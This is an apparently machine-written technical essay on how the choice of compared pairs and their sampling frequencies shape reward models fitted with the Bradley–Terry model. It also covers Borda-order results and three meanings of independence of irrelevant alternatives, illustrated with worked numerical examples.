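# How the choice of compared pairs changes learned rewards, and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

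## Fitting a reward to paired comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how good people would find the response. Developers fit reward models to people's choices because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick between two answers. They then use the fitted scores to train the language model. Nearly all of this work uses a statistical model that assumes one score per response accounts for the choices people make. When people disagree in ways that no single score can express, the fitted scores depend on which responses the developers compare and how often they show each pair. Asking more people about the same pairs does not remove that dependence.

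### From choices to a trained model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce responses with high rewards. At this stage the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions.

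A labeller reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Some interfaces offer a graded scale (Anthropic's early work used eight levels, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other), but developers commonly reduce the rating to a choice between the two before fitting the reward. The two responses usually come from the model in training or a close relative, because comparisons of outputs like the model's own seem to help it most. Lambert cautions that the chosen response is only better than the one shown beside it, and both may be wrong.

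The last step weighs reward against drift. Write $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model before this step, and $r$ for the reward. Training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. If the policy could take any form at all, the best one for a prompt $x$ would be

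$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A response $y$ therefore gains probability exponentially in its reward, and a small $\beta$ makes the exponent steep.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Zermelo introduced the usual model of paired comparisons in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formulated it again in 1952. Fix one prompt and number its responses. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response $i$ a score $r_i$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $i$ to $j$ at

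$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}, \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring option has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 2, an 88% chance. The difference in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring option is preferred.

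*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions needed to apply this formula to human labels. Every response has one true value. Each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias and picks the response whose perceived value is higher. The difference between an annotator's two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. Under these assumptions, disagreement is scatter around a common value, which may not fit a population in which half the people want short answers and half want long ones.

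To fit the scores, let $n_{ij}$ be the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$, and $w_{ij}$ the number in which people chose $i$. The log-likelihood, which Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, give in this form, is

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i<j} \Big[\, w_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j) + (n_{ij}-w_{ij}) \log \sigma(r_j - r_i) \Big].$$

The fitted scores are those that maximize $\ell$. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "logistic regression on reward differences". Only differences between scores affect $\ell$, so adding 5 to every score for the prompt leaves it unchanged, and the data don't determine the scores' overall level. Han and colleagues set the level by convention, requiring the scores to sum to zero, though fixing one response's score at zero would work as well. A learned reward of 3.2 can be interpreted only by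 comparing it with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

With two responses the fit takes three lines. Suppose 100 people compare them and 60 choose response 1. Writing $d = r_1 - r_2$,

$$\ell(d) = 60 \log \sigma(d) + 40 \log \sigma(-d), \qquad \ell'(d) = 60 - 100\,\sigma(d).$$

The derivative vanishes at $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, which gives $d = \ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5 = 0.405$.

This small difference in reward can have a large effect on the policy. By the formula for the best policy, a reward difference of 0.405 multiplies the odds between the two responses by $e^{0.405/\beta}$, which is about 58 at $\beta = 0.1$. So if two responses were equally likely before training, a 60–40 split in the comparisons moves them to roughly 98% and 2%.

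Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It takes the formula for the best policy under a reward $r$ and solves it for $r$, which gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. It then substitutes this expression for $r$ in the Bradley–Terry likelihood. Fitting the policy to the comparisons therefore also fits a reward, using the same likelihood and pairs as a separate reward model would.

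### Candidates, graph and frequencies

The candidate set is the set of responses to a prompt that can appear in a comparison. The comparison graph has a point for each of these responses and a line between any two that people have compared. Each line is labeled with the number of comparisons, which is $n_{ij}$ in the likelihood. For example, suppose there are four responses, and the pair 1–2 has 400 comparisons, 2–3 has 300, 3–4 has 200 and 1–3 has 100. The graph has no line for 1–4 or 2–4 because people never compared those pairs.

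The sampling frequency of a pair is its share of all comparisons, here 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for the four lines. A response has a sampling frequency too: response 2 appears in 700 of the 1,000 comparisons, or 70%, and response 4 in only 20%. (These shares add up to 200%, since every comparison involves two responses.)

Developers set these frequencies even if they don't think about them. A common procedure samples both responses from a language model, so a pair's frequency is proportional to the product of the two responses' probabilities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a model that produces four responses, a, b, c and d, with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Labellers would then compare b with c fifteen times as often as a with d.

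Real comparison graphs for reward models are also much sparser than the square. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by people's votes. Its data covered 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so the graph for a prompt may be a single line between two responses. A neural network then has to generalize across prompts.

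### Noise, and a change in what the fit estimates

The choice of pairs always affects the noise in the estimate, meaning how far the fitted scores are from their long-run values because a limited number of people answered. In some populations, it also changes the long-run values themselves. Statisticians call the quantity that an estimate approaches as data accumulate its estimand. The estimand of a reward fitted to comparisons is the limiting reward, which the fit approaches as the number of comparisons grows while the sampling frequencies stay fixed.

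Noise is the more familiar of the two. In the 60–40 example, the standard error of the difference is $1/\sqrt{100 \times 0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.20$, half the size of the difference. With 10,000 comparisons it falls to 0.02. In a larger graph, the error for a pair depends on every route between the two responses. Han and colleagues measure this by treating the graph as an electrical network in which each line's conductance is proportional to its number of comparisons. The main term in their error bound grows with the square root of the resistance between the two points. In the square, responses 1 and 2 are connected by a direct line with many comparisons and by a detour through 3. Responses 1 and 4 have no direct line, and every route between them runs through the bottom edge. If all four responses are equally good, the standard error is about 0.09 for the difference between 1 and 2 and about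 0.19 for the difference between 1 and 4. Both shrink towards zero as the counts grow. As long as the Bradley–Terry model is true and the graph is connected, a bad choice of pairs only increases the number of comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy.

The other effect is easier to see in an example without preferences. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, consider an analyst who fits a straight line to a curved relation. Suppose $y = x^2$ without noise. If the observed values of $x$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line has slope 1; if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, it has slope 3. The curve is the same in both cases, and more data would change neither slope. If the relation were a straight line, the slope would be the same wherever the observations fell. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations II*, generalize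 this by defining a fitted quantity as well specified when its target does not depend on where the analyst collected the observations.

In a reward fit, the compared pair plays the part of $x$. The Bradley–Terry counterpart of straightness is that log-odds add up along a path. If 60% of people prefer response 1 to 2 and 60% prefer 2 to 3, each difference is 0.405, so the difference between 1 and 3 must be 0.811 and the model requires 69% of people to prefer 1 to 3. Nothing obliges a population to comply. Consider ten people:

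- five rank the responses 1, 2, 3;
- three rank them 3, 2, 1;
- one ranks them 2, 3, 1, and one ranks them 3, 1, 2.

Six of the ten people prefer response 1 to response 2, six prefer 2 to 3, and five prefer 1 to 3. The win rates (the share of people who prefer one response to another when shown the two) are thus 60%, 60% and 50%. No three scores reproduce all of these win rates, so the model is misspecified. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call the model correctly specified when some assignment of scores reproduces all the win rates.

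Three developers each ask about two of the three pairs and can collect as many answers as they like. Two reward differences can fit two win rates exactly, so the same arithmetic as before gives the limiting rewards.

| Pairs compared | $r_1 - r_2$ | $r_2 - r_3$ | $r_1 - r_3$ | Order by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 2–3 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.811 | 1, then 2, then 3 |
| 2–3 and 1–3 | −0.405 | 0.405 | 0 | 2 first; 1 and 3 tie |
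| 1–2 and 1–3 | 0.405 | −0.405 | 0 | 1 and 3 tie; 2 last |

Response 2 ranks first, second or last, although the ten people are the same throughout. Every developer's model fits its data perfectly, so none of them would notice a problem from the quality of the fit.

Leaving a pair out is an extreme design, but including all three does not settle the matter, because the fit then has to compromise. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, derive the form of the compromise for DPO, and the same algebra holds for a separate reward model. With $p_{ij}$ for the win rate of $i$ over $j$, the limiting reward minimizes

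$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij} \,\|\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)\big),$$

where each KL term measures the mismatch between the true win rate and the fitted one. If some set of scores makes every mismatch zero, the weights $n_{ij}$ have nothing to act on and any connected graph leads to the same scores. If no such set exists, the weights decide which mismatches stay small. When the developers draw both responses independently from one distribution, the resulting order is that of the Borda score, the probability that a person prefers a response to a rival drawn at random from that distribution.

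Misspecification can also arise without disagreement. In an example by Gopalan and colleagues, everybody's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 for three responses, but the policy has a single adjustable parameter and cannot express those rewards. For small departures from the starting policy, it can only raise the implied reward of response 1 by some amount $\alpha$ and lower that of response 2 by the same amount, leaving response 3 unchanged. If nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, where the true gap is 1, DPO settles near $\alpha = 1$ and ranks response 1 above response 2, even though response 2 is the best of the three. If nearly all are between responses 2 and 3, where the true gap is 2, DPO settles near $\alpha = -2$ and ranks response 2 first.

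There is less reason to expect that such a set exists for pooled human labels. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons from many evaluators yields a score that reflects the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function, and there is no neutral "human preference" behind it. This is right when the model is misspecified but too strong otherwise, because if the win rates follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the sampling scheme does not affect the score in the long run, however varied the evaluators are.

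Buja and colleagues show that, under misspecification, the estimate varies from one dataset to the next because both the answers and the observations themselves are random. Two teams that sample pairs from the same language model will draw slightly different graphs, and if the reward model is misspecified, each graph gives the fit a slightly different target. A standard error that treats the pairs as fixed omits this variation.

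## What the fitted reward converges to when people disagree

If no scores reproduce all the win rates, a fit to every pair must get some of them wrong, and one equation per response determines how it distributes the errors. With three responses, a reader can solve these equations by hand.

### Three responses and three opinions

Suppose a prompt has three candidate responses, A, B and C, and the population holds three opinions about them:

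- 60% of people rank them A, B, C;
- 30% rank them B, C, A;
- 10% rank them C, B, A.

Only the largest group puts A above either B or C, so A's win rate against each is 60%. Everyone except the smallest group puts B above C, so B's win rate against C is 90%.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. Here the log-odds of A over B are $\ln 1.5 = 0.405$ and those of B over C are $\ln 9 = 2.197$. Scores that match both put A above C by 2.603, which would mean that 93% of people prefer A to C. The true figure is 60%, so no scores reproduce all three win rates.

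Everyone in this population has consistent preferences, and so does the majority, since most people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, call A the Condorcet winner because it beats every rival in a majority vote. Disagreement can also make majority preferences form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people each rank three responses consistently, yet two of them prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a cycle like this. The population above has no cycle, but the Bradley–Terry model is still misspecified for it because of the sizes of the majorities. A is the favourite of 60% of people and the last choice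 of everyone else, while B is nobody's last choice.

### The balance equations

The fitted scores maximize the log-likelihood $\ell$, so its derivative with respect to each score must be zero. The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$. Each pair that includes response $i$ therefore contributes $w_{ij}(1-\sigma(r_i-r_j))$ from the comparisons that $i$ won and $-(n_{ij}-w_{ij})\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)$ from those it lost. These add up to

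$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_i} = \sum_{j}\big[\,w_{ij} - n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big].$$

As the data grow, $w_{ij}$ approaches $n_{ij}p_{ij}$, where $p_{ij}$ is the win rate of $i$ over $j$. The limiting reward thus satisfies, for every response $i$,

$$\sum_{j} n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j) = \sum_{j} n_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

The left side is the number of comparisons that the fitted model predicts $i$ will win, and the right side is the number that $i$ does win. *Prediction and Evaluation in College Hockey using the Bradley-Terry-Zermelo Model* (2020) applies the same rule to sports, fitting strengths so that each team's predicted wins equal its actual wins. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits a proof to Fienberg in 1979. Since $\ell$ is concave, any solution is a maximum. If the graph is connected and every win rate lies strictly between 0 and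 1, there is only one solution once the analyst has fixed the level.

The equations constrain only each response's total wins, so a fit can predict too few wins against one rival as long as it predicts equally many extra wins against the others combined.

Suppose now that people compare all three pairs equally often. Dividing by the common count, A's predicted win rates must sum to $0.6+0.6=1.2$, B's to $0.4+0.9=1.3$ and C's to $0.4+0.1=0.5$. Let $t$ be the amount by which the fit understates A's win rate over B. To keep A's total at 1.2, it must overstate A's win rate over C by $t$. That takes $t$ away from C, so C must gain $t$ against B, and the fit understates B's win rate over C by $t$ as well. The three predicted win rates are therefore $0.6-t$, $0.6+t$ and $0.9-t$. They come from scores, so their odds must multiply:

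$$\frac{0.6-t}{0.4+t}\times\frac{0.9-t}{0.1+t}=\frac{0.6+t}{0.4-t}.$$

At $t=0$ the left side is 13.5 and the right side is 1.5. As $t$ grows, the left side falls and the right side rises, and they meet at $t=0.136$.

| Pair | People who prefer the first | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46.4% |
| A over C | 60% | 73.6% |
| B over C | 90% | 76.4% |

With C's score set at zero, A scores $\ln(0.736/0.264)=1.03$ and B scores $\ln(0.764/0.236)=1.17$. B leads by 0.15, although 60% of people prefer A to B, because B beats C 90% of the time. Without C in the candidate set, A would lead by 0.405. A policy trained on this reward with $\beta=0.1$ would multiply the odds of B against A by about 4.3.

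With more responses, one can solve the balance equations by iteration. Write $s_i=e^{r_i}$ for the strength of response $i$ and $W_i$ for its total wins. The equations then rearrange to

$$s_i=\frac{W_i}{\sum_{j} n_{ij}/(s_i+s_j)}.$$

Zermelo's procedure starts from any positive strengths, puts them into the right side of the equation to get new strengths, and repeats. With equal starting strengths, the three responses have scores of 0.88, 0.96 and 0 after one pass, and 1.02, 1.14 and 0 after two. According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), the procedure always converges but can be slow. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) mentions Newton's method, applied to the derivative of the likelihood, as a simple alternative. Every method that maximizes the likelihood gives the same scores, so the choice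 of algorithm affects only how long the computation takes.

### Why the order is the Borda order

Suppose developers draw both responses in each comparison independently from one distribution $D$, which gives response $j$ probability $D_j$. Then $n_{ij}$ is proportional to $D_iD_j$, and dividing the balance equation for $i$ by $D_i$ leaves

$$\sum_j D_j\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_j D_j\,p_{ij}.$$

The right side is the Borda score of $i$. (If the rival drawn from $D$ is $i$ itself, both sides count half a win.) To see what the left side does, define

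$$f(t)=\sum_j D_j\,\sigma(t-r_j).$$

The balance equation is now $f(r_i)=\text{Borda}(i)$. Every term of $f$ increases with $t$, so $f$ does too, and $f$ is the same function for every response. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. This is how Halpern and colleagues prove the result. With equal probabilities, A, B and C have Borda scores of 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, and the fitted rewards also rank B first, A second and C third.

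The proof assumes that every response faces the same mix of rivals. If the developers choose pairs by some other rule, the balance equations still hold, but $f$ differs from one response to the next and the order need not be a Borda order. The proof also assumes that each response has a separate, freely adjustable score, which a neural network may not provide.

Halpern and colleagues trace the result back to Zermelo, who had the identity between predicted and observed wins. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford, and Daniels and Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley–Terry model, so for them the identity was a way to compute the true strengths. Without that assumption, the identity describes what the fit does to arbitrary win rates. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson and colleagues with the statement closest to their own.

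Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to reward models, and they credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar earlier findings. They study hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions the labeller received. For example, people judged helpfulness in one part of Anthropic's public comparison dataset and harmlessness in another, and the input to a reward model trained on both parts does not show which question the labeller was answering. The theorem assumes unlimited data and pairs chosen uniformly at random. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove the same ordering for DPO, with responses drawn from any single distribution.

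Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on the squares of the scores, because without it the fit may have no finite solution. For example, if everyone prefers one response to all the others, the likelihood keeps rising as that response's score goes to infinity. When all responses are equally frequent, the penalty only adds a multiple of $r_i$ to $f(r_i)$, so the fit keeps the Borda order. When frequencies differ, the added term is proportional to $r_i/D_i$, which shrinks the scores of rare responses more. A strongly penalized fit can therefore depart from the Borda order.

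It is debatable whether the Borda order is a good one. An argument for B is that it is the compromise, acceptable to everyone, whereas 40% of people are firmly against A. Halpern and colleagues give the usual objection that rewarding broad acceptability can favour bland responses over distinctive ones. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with summaries. A third of people strongly prefer long ones (a reward of 4, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), a third prefer short ones just as strongly, and a third slightly prefer medium. Medium summaries have a lower average reward (1) than long or short ones (1.33 each), but they win 50.3% of their comparisons against either and so come first in the Borda order.

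Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case with higher stakes. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from customers, most of whom have high incomes and prefer responses about topics other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, even though this hurts the students who need it much more than it helps the majority. This happens because a comparison records only which response a person prefers, not how much it matters to them.

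Someone may think B deserves to win as a compromise because nobody ranks it last, but it's harder to see why B's place should depend on the distribution $D$, and so on how often a language model happened to produce C. B's place depends on $D$ because the fit estimates scores from comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people instead rated each response on a numerical scale, a least-squares fit would converge to each response's average rating. That average doesn't depend on which other responses the developers include, assuming that people's ratings don't shift with what else they see.

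### The sampling distribution always matters under misspecification

In the running population, C comes last under any independent sampling of the three responses, because it does no better than A or B against any opponent. But the order of A and B depends on how often C is drawn. A does better than B against A and B but worse against C, so A has the higher Borda score only when C makes up less than a quarter of the draws.

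Munos and colleagues prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. They consider the Bradley–Terry reward that best fits comparisons between responses drawn independently from a policy $\pi$. If the fitted win rate differs from the true one for some pair $y, y'$, then there is another policy $\pi'$, able to produce the same responses as $\pi$, for which the best-fitting reward is different.

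The proof builds $\pi'$ by halving the probability of every response except $y'$ and giving the freed probability to $y'$, whose own probability grows by a factor $c$. For any table of win rates $Q$, whether true or fitted, write $Q(y\succ\pi)$ for the average win rate of $y$ against responses drawn from $\pi$. Changing from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ gives

$$Q(y\succ\pi')=\tfrac12\,Q(y\succ\pi)+\big(c-\tfrac12\big)\,\pi(y')\,Q(y\succ y').$$

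The first term is the same for the true and fitted tables, because the balance equation for $y$ holds under $\pi$. The second term differs between them, because the fit gets the pair $y$ and $y'$ wrong. The old scores therefore do not satisfy the balance equation for $y$ under $\pi'$, and a fit to data from $\pi'$ must produce different scores.

As a numerical example of the same step, let the frequencies be equal, $y$ be A and $y'$ be B. The fit gives A a 46.4% win rate against B instead of the true 60%. The new policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. A's true average win rate against this policy is 58.3%, but the old scores predict 51.5%, so they cannot be the new optimum. Refitting puts A's score 0.15 above B's.

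Munos and colleagues state in their theorem that the score difference between $y$ and $y'$ must change, but they prove only that the difference between $y$ and at least one other response changes. This is enough to show that the reward depends on the sampling distribution, but not that the change is large or that it reverses the ranking of any two responses. They use the result to argue for fitting a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the win rate directly, which is the starting point of their method, Nash learning.

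### Pooling people who each follow the model

Real labellers sometimes make inconsistent choices, unlike the people in the running example. Even if each person's choices are noisy in exactly the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the pooled choices generally don't fit the model.

Shirali and colleagues prove this with a test on three responses. If the model holds, $p_{12}\,p_{23}\,p_{31}$ must equal $p_{13}\,p_{32}\,p_{21}$, because both products have the same numerator and the same denominator. They then mix two equally common types of people who each follow the model exactly, one with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and the other with rewards of 1, 2 and 4. For the mixture, the two products are 0.0478 and 0.0491, so the model does not hold.

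The products differ because pooling averages probabilities, whereas the model requires log-odds to add. The logistic curve is not a straight line, so the log-odds of an average probability are not the average of the log-odds. In the mixture, the log-odds are 1 for preferring response 2 to response 1 and 1.42 for preferring 3 to 2. If these added, 91.9% of people would prefer 3 to 1, but the actual figure is 91.7%.

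A gap of 0.2 percentage points is unlikely to matter. The two types agree on the order of the responses and differ only in how strongly they favour the third. Disagreement about the order can have a more serious effect. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the people give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. If the first two responses are equally frequent, raising the share of the third from 2% to 4% of the draws moves the first response's fitted reward from below the second's to above it. This small change is enough because the first two nearly tie when people compare them directly (49.8% to 50.2%).

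A single set of scores can seldom reproduce the win rates of a mixture, because $n$ responses have $n(n-1)/2$ win rates but only $n-1$ independent score differences. With two responses, one score difference always fits the one win rate. With three, the win rates must satisfy one condition. According to a passage quoted in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses have 36 win rates and 8 independent score differences, so the win rates must satisfy 28 conditions. A mixture meets them all if its types share the same score differences, and otherwise only by coincidence.

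So we can safely assume that the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified for pooled labels to some degree. It is more useful for a developer to know how far the win rates are from the nearest Bradley–Terry model, because that distance limits how much the choice of pairs can change the reward.

### When the dependence disappears or does less harm

If some set of scores reproduces every win rate, the choice of pairs doesn't affect the limiting reward as long as the graph is connected. The Borda order is then also the same under every distribution, because a response with a higher true score has a higher win rate against every other response.

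Han and colleagues extend this to the more realistic case where the number of items grows with the data. They prove that the largest error among all the scores goes to zero for a general class of fixed designs, subject to conditions on how well connected the comparison graph is, whereas earlier theory often required the graph to be fairly homogeneous. Their error bound depends on the connectivity of the whole graph as well as the resistance between two items. They also show that if the pairs are chosen in advance and a further balancing condition holds, the estimated score difference is approximately normal, which justifies the usual confidence intervals. These results all assume that the Bradley–Terry model is true.

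Rewards fitted under different samplings can agree on the order of two responses even when no scores fit the win rates. If response $i$ does at least as well as $j$ against every candidate and better against some, $i$ gets the higher reward under any independent sampling that includes all the candidates. This is why C stays last in the running population under every such sampling. A developer who cares only about which response comes first could therefore get a stable answer from a misspecified reward. The score differences would still change with the sampling frequencies, though, and those differences affect the policy.

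Xiao and colleagues defend the usual practice on different grounds. They argue that RLHF works well, even though its reward step fails standard tests of social choice such as ranking a Condorcet winner first, because developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. Suppose one person compares each pair of responses to a prompt. Every observed win rate is then 0 or 1, and a response's total wins equal the number of rivals it beat. Because every pair is compared equally often, the fitted reward orders responses by their total wins. A response that beat all the others therefore comes first, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the fit recovers it.

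In this theorem, the majority on each pair is a single person's label. Suppose a different person, chosen at random from the running population, labels each of the three pairs. A wins both its comparisons with probability $0.6\times0.6=36\%$, and B wins both of its comparisons with probability $0.4\times0.9=36\%$. C wins both 4% of the time, and the remaining 24% of the time the labels form a cycle and the three scores are equal. When one option wins both its comparisons, the fit ranks it first, but that option is B as often as it is A, the population's Condorcet winner. The theorem describes how faithfully the reward reflects the dataset, which may itself reflect the population poorly.

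The condition also requires one comparison for every pair. Developers do not meet it if they sample pairs from a language model or compare only two of the many responses it could give.

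## Three meanings of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and which of them fail

Adding C to the candidate set puts B ahead of A, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Researchers describe results like this in two seemingly contradictory ways, which can both be right because "independence of irrelevant alternatives" has more than one meaning. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) blame the assumption in reward models that this independence holds, while Shirali and colleagues list a violation of it among the drawbacks of DPO.

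Xu and colleagues use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" to mean Luce's choice axiom, a claim about how people choose from menus of different sizes. The complaint about DPO concerns the procedure that combines many people's choices into one order, and the economist Kenneth Arrow used the phrase for a requirement on such procedures. People who study tournaments have a third condition, the independence of irrelevant matches. Under all three, something outside a pair of options should make no difference to the pair, so it's easy to confuse arguments about them. The Bradley–Terry model assumes Luce's axiom. The fitted reward violates Arrow's condition, and whether it violates the independence of irrelevant matches depends on which pairs the developers compare.

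### Luce's axiom and longer menus

Luce's choice axiom holds that the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options does not change when other options join the menu. For any menus $S$ and $T$ that both contain $x$ and $y$,

$$\frac{P(x \mid S)}{P(y \mid S)} = \frac{P(x \mid T)}{P(y \mid T)}.$$

Xu and colleagues illustrate a violation of Luce's axiom with guesses at a person's favourite pet. Half the people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so on a menu of "dog" and "cat" each word gets 50% of the choices. If "feline" is added, people who prefer cats split evenly between "cat" and "feline". "Dog" keeps 50% and the other two words get 25% each, so the ratio of "dog" to "cat" rises from 1 to 2. Luce's axiom requires that ratio to stay at 1, so each word would get a third of the choices, and adding a synonym for "cat" would lower the share for "dog".

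The population in the running example also violates the axiom. When people choose between A and B, 60% pick A and 40% pick B, a ratio of 1.5. When they pick a favourite from all three responses, 60% pick A, 30% pick B and 10% pick C, so the ratio of A to B is 2.

Luce's axiom implies the Bradley–Terry model for menus of two options. Suppose the axiom holds and every option has some chance of being picked. On the menu of A, B and C, the ratio of A's probability to C's is the ratio of A's to B's times the ratio of B's to C's. The axiom says each ratio is the same on a menu of two, so the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. The win rates of the population in the running example don't meet this condition.

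Luce wrote about individuals, as Shirali and colleagues point out, but a reward model applies his axiom to a group of people. The axiom might describe each person well and still be false of the group, as the mixtures of Bradley–Terry choosers in the previous section show.

Longer menus can reverse the learned ranking of two responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and a developer shows them A, B and A′, a paraphrase of A that everyone likes exactly as much as A. The people who prefer A split evenly between the two versions, so A and A′ each get 30% of the choices and B gets 40%. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to longer menus gives each response a share proportional to $e^{r}$, so the fit puts B above A by $\ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288$. A fit to pairs would have put A above B by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. Xu and colleagues use these percentages in a thought experiment.

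They also prove a general result, for a population with two types of people. Each type likes one category of responses, and nobody has a preference within a category. A language model draws the $k$ responses on each menu independently, and $\zeta$ is the probability that it draws from the category that the majority likes. With $k \geq 3$ and unlimited data, the fit gives the minority's category the higher reward whenever the majority's share of the population is below

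$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^k}{1 - \zeta^k - (1-\zeta)^k}.$$

$F$ is the average fraction of a menu that the majority's category fills, counting only menus that contain both categories. This is also the share of choices that the category would get if all rewards were equal. If people choose the category less often than that, the fit gives it a lower reward than the other category. With $\zeta = 0.8$ and four responses per menu, $F$ is 66%, so a category preferred by a 60% majority gets the lower reward. A language model that already produces mostly what the majority wants has a high $\zeta$, which raises $F$ and makes this reversal more likely.

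Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect with a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", they collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, instructed to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. After training on 800 pairs with one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. After training on 800 menus with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. This is expected, because the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. The demonstration used one prompt, simulated annotators and an unbalanced menu (Xu and colleagues say that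 other prompts gave similar results), but menus like these do occur. For example, a support agent may pick one of several replies that a language model suggests, and developers can train on the agent's pick.

Yet Xu and colleagues find the flaw "not pronounced" when developers fit a reward to pairs and then train a policy on it. This is because, in their two-type population, any pair with both categories has one response from each, so $F$ is exactly one half and the majority always prevails. Nobody in that population has a preference within a category, so every mixed pair also has the same win rate and every other pair splits evenly. Two scores reproduce all of these win rates, so the Bradley–Terry model is correctly specified for pairs in that population, even though it can be wrong about longer menus. The finding therefore doesn't carry over to people who rank the responses in more varied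 ways. In the running population, for example, the model is already wrong about pairs.

Even in the two-type population, some methods fail when they learn from pairs. Inclusive learning trains a language model to produce responses in proportion to how many people choose them, and uses each response's log-probability as its reward. Suppose 60% of people like a category with 10 responses and 40% like one with 100. The comparisons imply that each response in the smaller category should be 1.5 times as probable as each response in the larger one. The categories then get probability in the ratio 15 to 100, so the model produces what most people want only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to bias the model towards long answers, since there are many more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one.

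### Arrow's condition and the reversal of A and B

Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives applies to rules that combine a population's rankings into one collective ranking. It requires the collective order of any two options to depend only on how individuals order those two. It does not concern menus or how individuals choose.

*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. In it, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% then move Rubio to last place, Kasich wins with 60% of the first places, though no voter has changed their order of Kasich and Trump. Counting first places therefore violates Arrow's condition. For Maskin,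 the compelling reason to want the condition is that it prevents spoilers like Rubio.

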